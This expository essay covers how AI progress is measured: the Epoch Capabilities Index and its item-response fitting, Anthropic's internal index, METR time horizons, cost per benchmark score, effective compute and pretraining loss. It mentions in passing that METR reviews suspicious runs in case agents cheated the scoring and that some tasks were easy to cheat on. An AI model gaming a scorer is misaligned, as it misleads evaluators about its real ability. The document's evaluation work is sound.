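A test that has filled up still contains information about weaker models, and a test that everyone fails today will contain information about stronger ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out how to join such tests into a single long scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on their method. It borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

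*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It receives no information about release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes out of the scores alone.

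A small example shows how the joining works. Suppose there are two tests, one easy and one hard, each with a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which we can set at 0. Model B takes both and scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. According to the table above, B's capability is 2 and the hard test's difficulty is 4. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is also 4. C is therefore four units ahead of A on the scale, even though they have no test in common.

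That comparison depends entirely on B. If B had scored 95% on the easy test, its capability would be 3, the difficulty of the hard test would be 5, and C's capability would also rise to 5. A seven-point difference near the ceiling of the easy test would therefore have raised C's estimated capability, even though C never took that test. Real data contain many such links, which reduces this problem. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index covers 41 benchmarks, and Google DeepMind paid for the original paper.

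The slopes explain why some tests saturate much faster than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

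If the best models improved by 14 index points a year, roughly the recent pace, their scores would rise from 20% to 80% in under a year on ARC-AGI but take two and a half years to do so on WeirdML. Someone watching only ARC-AGI would think progress was explosive. For this reason, Ho and colleagues warn against inferring that progress has accelerated when several benchmarks saturate in quick succession.

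Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch replaced the index's original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and a better basis for comparing two models. The ranges matter because differences between models can be small. In Epoch's September data, Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, while each model's uncertainty interval was about six points wide.

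The new procedure can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of these values affects the results. This is probably because a small change in the cut-off makes a large difference to the log-odds of a perfect score. Moving it from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3, as much as going from 50% to 91%. If the index used only a test as steep as ARC-AGI, that would add 11 ECI points. The procedure also assumes that scores vary less near the ends of the scale, which gives near-perfect scores more influence. Saturation therefore still affects the index, which needs tests that the best models fail fairly often.

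### What the index cannot show

The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add ten to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Epoch therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. One point is a twentieth of the gap between them, so you can't tell from the scores alone what a model at 170 can do that a model at 160 can't.

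Ho and colleagues tried to interpret their capability scores by matching them to METR's time horizons. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. They still call this interpretation fairly speculative.

The index's ranking of models is more reliable than the distances between them. When Epoch AI refitted the index with extra data from before 2023, the largest change in rank was five places out of well over a hundred. The distances depend on the assumed S-shaped curve, and a different one could widen the gaps between the top models without changing the ranking. Claims that progress is accelerating depend on the size of these gaps.

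The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Because they use each benchmark's average score rather than its individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. When nearly every model fails a test, as happens with the newest and hardest ones, the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve and reveal little about how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues suspect their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

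A single number also can't show how uneven a model's abilities are. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that two dimensions account for most of the variation in scores. One is roughly what the index measures. The analysis's author named the other "Claudiness", meaning good at code and poor at vision and mathematics.

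This unevenness may matter more than the missing unit for judging the stage of transformation. AI research needs a mixture of skills, and the weakest may limit how fast it progresses. A model could gain ten points through mathematics alone without becoming any more useful to a research team. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, so readers can track progress in each. It has also tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of employees.

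### Anthropic's version

Anthropic runs its own version of the index, the AECI. According to the notes page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins these to Epoch's public data, but few models and tests appear in both sets, so the link is weak, like the one through Model B. Scores on the two indexes are not comparable.

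An internal index can include models before their release, and nobody outside can have posted its questions online. But outsiders can't inspect the tests, and most of the hundreds of benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars.

Anthropic looks for acceleration by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it. With Mythos Preview as the latest point, splitting at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.9 and splitting at Sonnet 4.5 gave 2.0. Splitting at Opus 4.6, the most recent of the three, gave 4.3, because very few models were left to determine the later slope. All three ratios indicate acceleration, but 4.3 and 1.9 would have very different implications for the feedback loop. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. METR also used the slope of this index when it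 later found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

### The 2024 trend break

The clearest bend in the public index came in 2024. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

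Epoch then tested the result by repeating the calculation on thousands of random resamplings of the data. The line with a bend beat the straight line in 80% to 90% of them, depending on the criterion. The speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. I think the evidence for a break is fairly solid, but its size is uncertain and its date is too uncertain to rely on.

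Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the bend, although OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, five months after it, in September 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 update suggests how they could still explain it. Epoch fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found that the record score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line also starts almost five points above the other one. A single continuous line can't include a sudden jump, so it has to start rising faster before the jump happens, which probably made the estimated date of the bend earlier.

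*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had found nearly the same break, also in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times. This is weak confirmation, because the two analyses share most of their data. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. When capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast, the method detected the change within two to three months, given a moderate amount of noise. When there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag cases that deserve a closer look.

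The break also does not show who or what caused it. Reasoning models were a new method, and companies were putting more effort into reinforcement learning at the same time. People could have made both changes using AI only as a tool, so a near doubling of the slope is compatible with the first stage.

The index may have started rising faster again in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted. Extending Epoch's September trend line to early November gives about 168, and its 90% range for the next record ends just under 174. Epoch changed the index's method that same month, so the comparison is rough, and scores from later models are needed to tell whether the faster rise lasts.

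### Cost per score

Once the best models score near the maximum on a test, researchers can instead measure what it costs a model to reach a given score. That cost can keep halving long after the best score has stopped rising.

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold fall every year. In a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

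In the report's best-known example, cited in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), the price fell faster than the report's average of 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna by mid-2026. The price fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

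Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work that found falls of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, and a range of 10- to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. The estimate depends on the test and the score chosen.

A falling cost matters directly for the growth models in the previous section, because if a given level of ability becomes 13 times cheaper, the same budget pays for 13 times as many AI researchers of that quality. Better algorithms don't explain the whole fall, since chips also get cheaper and companies cut their margins to compete. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of compute has fallen only about a sixth as fast as the price of a benchmark score, so cheaper hardware seems to explain a small part. Tuning models to the benchmarks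 could explain more. A small, cheap model trained heavily on exam-like questions can match an expensive one on the exam and do much worse elsewhere, and leaked questions help cheap models as much as expensive ones.

Cost per score also covers only abilities that some model already has. It measures how fast those abilities are becoming affordable, not progress on tasks that every model still fails. A 13-fold yearly fall in cost would be an acceleration only if the yearly factor itself kept growing, say from 13 to 20 to 30, on the same tests and at the same scores.

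## Task length: how long a job AI can finish

METR measures AI capability in a unit that people already understand, the time a human expert needs to do the same job, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people constantly share METR's chart of these horizons online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports that suggestion depends on which tasks METR uses and whom it times.

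### How METR measures a time horizon

To time each task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, so it took an expert's figure instead.

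Next, an AI agent attempts every task alone, and a program scores the result. METR runs each task six times because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff also review suspicious runs in case the agent cheated the scoring.

METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that benchmark indices use, to the agent's successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in human time, the curve is

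*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)*

The left side is the log-odds of success. A better model has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The fit doesn't use the model's release date, so the method doesn't assume any growth over time.

The last step is to find where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. Suppose β is 0.6 and the curve crosses 50% at ten hours, where the log-odds are 0. At 80%, the model succeeds four times for every failure, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. Each halving of task length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so reaching 1.39 takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings. The task is then about a fifth as long, which puts the 80% horizon at about two hours. The table extends the calculation to higher success rates.

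| Success rate | Log-odds | Halvings needed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.7 | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 3 minutes |

The lower rows matter to anyone who wants to rely on an agent without checking its work, but they are also the least certain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The estimates also depend on the assumed curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that an agent may instead have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, and the 99% horizon in the example would be nine minutes instead of three.

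A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

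### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing about 3.3-fold a year, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. They predicted that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

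In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 revisions. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on. People quoted a doubling time of about four months from this version, so progress seemed to have become much faster in less than a year, but that comparison mixes two changes.

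| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The four-month figure is the 131 days in the middle row. About half of the drop from 196 days comes from leaving out models released before 2023, and the rest from the new tasks. The two versions agree over the whole period, although METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

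The new tasks steepened the trend because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The two models are 5.7 doublings apart on the original suite and 6.5 on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new doubling time is barely within the old margin of error, even though that margin allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs.

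Part of the speed-up around 2024 may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Nguyen and Fithian used the agents' results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this with the time people need. Difficulty generally rises steadily with each doubling of human time, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

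The best models crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. During those two years, a modest gain in ability would have produced a large gain in time horizon. This can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

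### Running out of long tasks

To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Estimates for the strongest models therefore depended on a small group of tasks whose lengths were mostly guesses.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to exhausting that group in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours, fewer than METR's 31, perhaps because she leaves out tasks of exactly eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, four of them on all six runs. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 12 after correcting a statistical error. The correction was small compared with the uncertainty range, 5.3 to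 66 hours.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours that falls entirely within the one for Opus 4.6. The two models are easier to tell apart than this overlap suggests, because both faced the same tasks and much of the uncertainty affects them equally. But from this result METR could say little about how far ahead Mythos Preview was. METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

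Cotra sees the widening margins of error in time-horizon estimates as a strength of the method. They widen as the hard tasks run out, so readers can see that the test is becoming less informative, whereas the margin of error on an ordinary benchmark shrinks as the test saturates.

A wide margin of error can't make up for missing tasks. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it skipped the full measurement and ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the advance roughly on trend, partly because of extra evidence from Anthropic. So from May until November 2026, while capabilities were advancing quickly, the best-known chart of AI progress could not reliably measure the best models.

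### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Opus 4.5 held the record for the longest time horizon, at about five hours. Cotra's median forecast that day was that the record would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

Five weeks later, METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 had almost reached the bottom of that range. Even the corrected figure of 12 hours was half of Cotra's median forecast, with ten months to go. By early March, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it.

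Footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* show where the first forecast went wrong. Cotra had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which came from the long-run trend, and adjusted it only slightly for the faster recent growth. Starting from five hours in January, the choice of period makes a large difference:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
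|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 to early 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra concluded that she should have used the most recent year instead of the previous seven. That would have worked well here, but a short period contains few models, so one lucky result can distort the trend.

By November the best measured horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the 100 hours she guessed in March. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed the tasks again and companies had stronger models that it had not measured. Still, the January forecast seems to have been too low by less than one doubling, and her March guess may have overcorrected.

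The early surprise also affected her view of when AI might take over AI research. In January she had given a 10% chance of this happening by the end of 2026, and other forecasters told her that was a bit high. In March she thought 10% was about right again, because she could no longer find a solid trend that would rule it out. Time horizons had previously been that trend, because when the best models could manage only two-hour tasks, anyone could argue that they were several doublings away from doing a researcher's job.

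### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that they estimated would take people much longer than those in the earlier suite, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

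Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so a model at 40 hours is two doublings away. At the current pace, that would take about seven months and put month-long software tasks within reach by mid-2027, well before the five-year limit that Kwa and colleagues set in 2025.

The new doubling time is shorter than the four months estimated in version 1.1 but longer than the 89 days estimated there for models since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a further acceleration. Because each figure comes from different tasks or different years, the safest reading is that the horizon has been doubling every three to four months since about 2024. That is fast but roughly steady exponential growth, which people could sustain without AI's help by spending more on reinforcement learning and computing power.

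METR's new suite can measure longer tasks, but its human times are less trustworthy because most of them are estimates. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each of many tasks would be slow and expensive. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, if experts judged day-long tasks correctly but overestimated week-long ones by a factor of two, one of the year's 3.3 doublings would be false, and the real doubling time would be about five months.

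A constant error in the human times does less harm. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much the uncertainty about human times matters, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 or 92.

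METR counts only successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who fail after many hours would presumably have needed even longer to succeed. When ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included failures, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger experts to harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical expert, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

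Length also becomes a worse guide to difficulty as tasks get longer. Ten thousand easy arithmetic problems would take one person about 83 hours, but nobody would call that an 83-hour task, because people could split it up. METR instead chooses tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. Cotra argues that such tasks get harder to find as their length approaches a month. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project often goes better when it is divided, and one that takes years nearly always needs dividing.

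If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and it might take two months to divide six months of work into pieces that can be done without that understanding. But agents are cheap to run and will do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, and this approach could work for many software projects.

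This matters for detecting acceleration. Horizons measured in one person's working time could start rising much faster because the extra hours add little difficulty, even if models were improving no faster than before. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. The two measures were nearly the same for the tasks METR had used until then, but they could diverge quickly once tasks last for weeks.

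### Clean tasks and messy work

An AI with a 40-hour horizon can't do everything an employee does in a week. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work takes an expert in an ordinary job. This error is in the opposite direction from the one caused by omitting failures, and nobody knows how far the two cancel out.

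The tasks are also less messy than most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and a definite test of success, and none requires the agent to negotiate with a colleague or find out what a customer wants. Kwa and colleagues found that even within their own suite, agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged an agent's work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are more than 30 times as long as those on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

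Time horizons vary widely between subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks. In mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, that gap puts computer use about two years behind.

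The time horizon for self-driving was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. For some abilities, the measure may not make sense. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder. METR found no subject in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. That supports the claim that AI is improving quickly in many areas, but it doesn't justify applying the software horizon to other jobs.

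AI research involves both kinds of work. Writing and debugging training code has clear tests of success, but choosing which experiment to run often doesn't. METR added tasks of the second kind during 2026. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it noticed that the model chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task and prioritized the wrong information. Before the release of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) used a task that requires open-ended research and a written report, as well as a test of conceptual argument.

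The November update included a task even closer to METR's own work, in which models designed new evaluations of AI and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

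The design task is a good test of research judgement because the people who scored the designs would have been the ones to use them, but it is narrow because it reflects one organisation's standards. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", an improvement on models from a year earlier, which had been "clearly below the bar". METR still found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be lower than the standard for real use.

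These ratings can't produce a doubling time because they have an order but no unit. Each one also requires an expert to read and judge the work. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who shares Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

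People who expect fast progress can argue that judgement, like computer use, lags behind coding but improves at a similar pace. In that case, models might design useful evaluations within a couple of years. People who expect slow progress can compare judgement to self-driving. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to judgement than to coding, which gives the slower view some support. One year of improvement on a few tasks is too little evidence to decide between the two views.

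The split between the two kinds of work shaped METR's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2. METR published the verdict in November, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text. METR judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's results in a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain about this.

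## Compute, algorithmic progress and training loss

Benchmarks and time horizons both require a finished model, and outsiders usually get access months after the company does. Inputs offer an earlier signal, because analysts can count chips, power contracts and spending before a training run begins. During the run, the company can track the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. None of these measures requires anyone to write exam questions or time human experts first. But they don't show what the resulting model can do, which is what the stages of transformation depend on.

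### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a poor guide to capability by itself, because better methods get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this:

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic progress*

The second factor is how many times more operations the methods of a reference year would have needed to produce an equally capable model. If a company triples its training compute in a year while its methods become six times as efficient, effective compute rises 18-fold. Algorithms account for about 62% of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

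Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold figure in December 2025 by comparing models' capability scores with the compute used to train them, and working out how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same score. If a score that took 6 × 10^25 operations one year takes 10^25 the next, efficiency has risen sixfold. Their method counts anything that raises scores without extra compute as algorithmic progress, including better training data and practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

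Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) cites Epoch AI's earlier estimate that efficiency grows about threefold a year. That estimate was based on how well models predict text, so it left out most of the gains from reinforcement learning. Efficiency doubles every 7.6 months if it grows threefold a year, and every 4.6 months if it grows sixfold.

Single results can be far above either average. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations, for roughly $0.5 million. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a gain that large would take more than two years. Part of the gap may be due to inefficiency in DeepSeek's training.

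Ho and colleagues also had to rely on public estimates of training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that these estimates have typically been too high for Anthropic's models. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

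If outsiders overestimated every model's training compute by the same factor, the sixfold annual rate would still be right. But if their estimates were accurate at first and three times too high two years later, the real efficiency gain over those two years would be 108-fold instead of 36-fold, or about tenfold a year.

### What this does to compute as a marker

California's AI safety law, SB 53, and several proposals for international agreements use training compute to decide which models need oversight. A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a more capable model every year as algorithms improve, so it can't reliably mark a stage of transformation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after.

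McCandlish draws a similar conclusion in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He says that compute tracks the frontier less well than outsiders expect, and that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs meant that regulation did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the lower threshold delays the same problem by about 15 months. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

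backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need too little compute to be noticed. In reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, pointed out that "most" Claude models leaves room for the biggest ones to have used more. He had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, and now thinks they took about half as many chips as he had assumed. If the strongest models still need more than 10^26 operations, monitoring could work for a while longer.

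Compute still helps tell the first two stages apart, because the sign of the second stage is algorithmic progress that compute and staff can't explain. Training runs could therefore stay the same size throughout the second stage while capabilities rose quickly. But human researchers who are good at saving compute could also get large gains from small runs, so Kaplan's disclosure doesn't show that AI caused the savings.

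Meanwhile, total spending on compute is growing fast. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Magic's larger run, at about five times GPT-3's compute, cost around $4 million. At the same price per operation, 10^26 operations would cost about $250 million, less than 3% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. The comparison is rough, but the final training of any one model is clearly a small part of total compute spending. The rest pays for experiments, failed or unreleased models, AI agents working inside the company, and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the concern, based on the growth models, that experiments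 could become the bottleneck.

### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a score. They take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

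*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n*

Suppose a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Researchers therefore also call the loss log-perplexity. They calculate the loss on text kept out of training, so that the model can't rely on memorized text.

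In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes training as building a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it only has to record where the text departs from the prediction. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 1.10 bits.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report losses from OpenAI's models. The table converts these losses, and its last column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

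| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Loss doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does, because a model can nearly always get slightly better at predicting what comes next. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss does have a floor, because some choices in a text, such as the name a programmer gives a variable, can't be predicted with certainty. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is, so loss doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

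Training loss also doesn't show what a model can do. OpenAI's models went from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and the models that produced new results in mathematics, but you couldn't infer so large a change in ability from those figures. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Companies can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well, but they have to test the model to learn what it can do.

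### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unpublished code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

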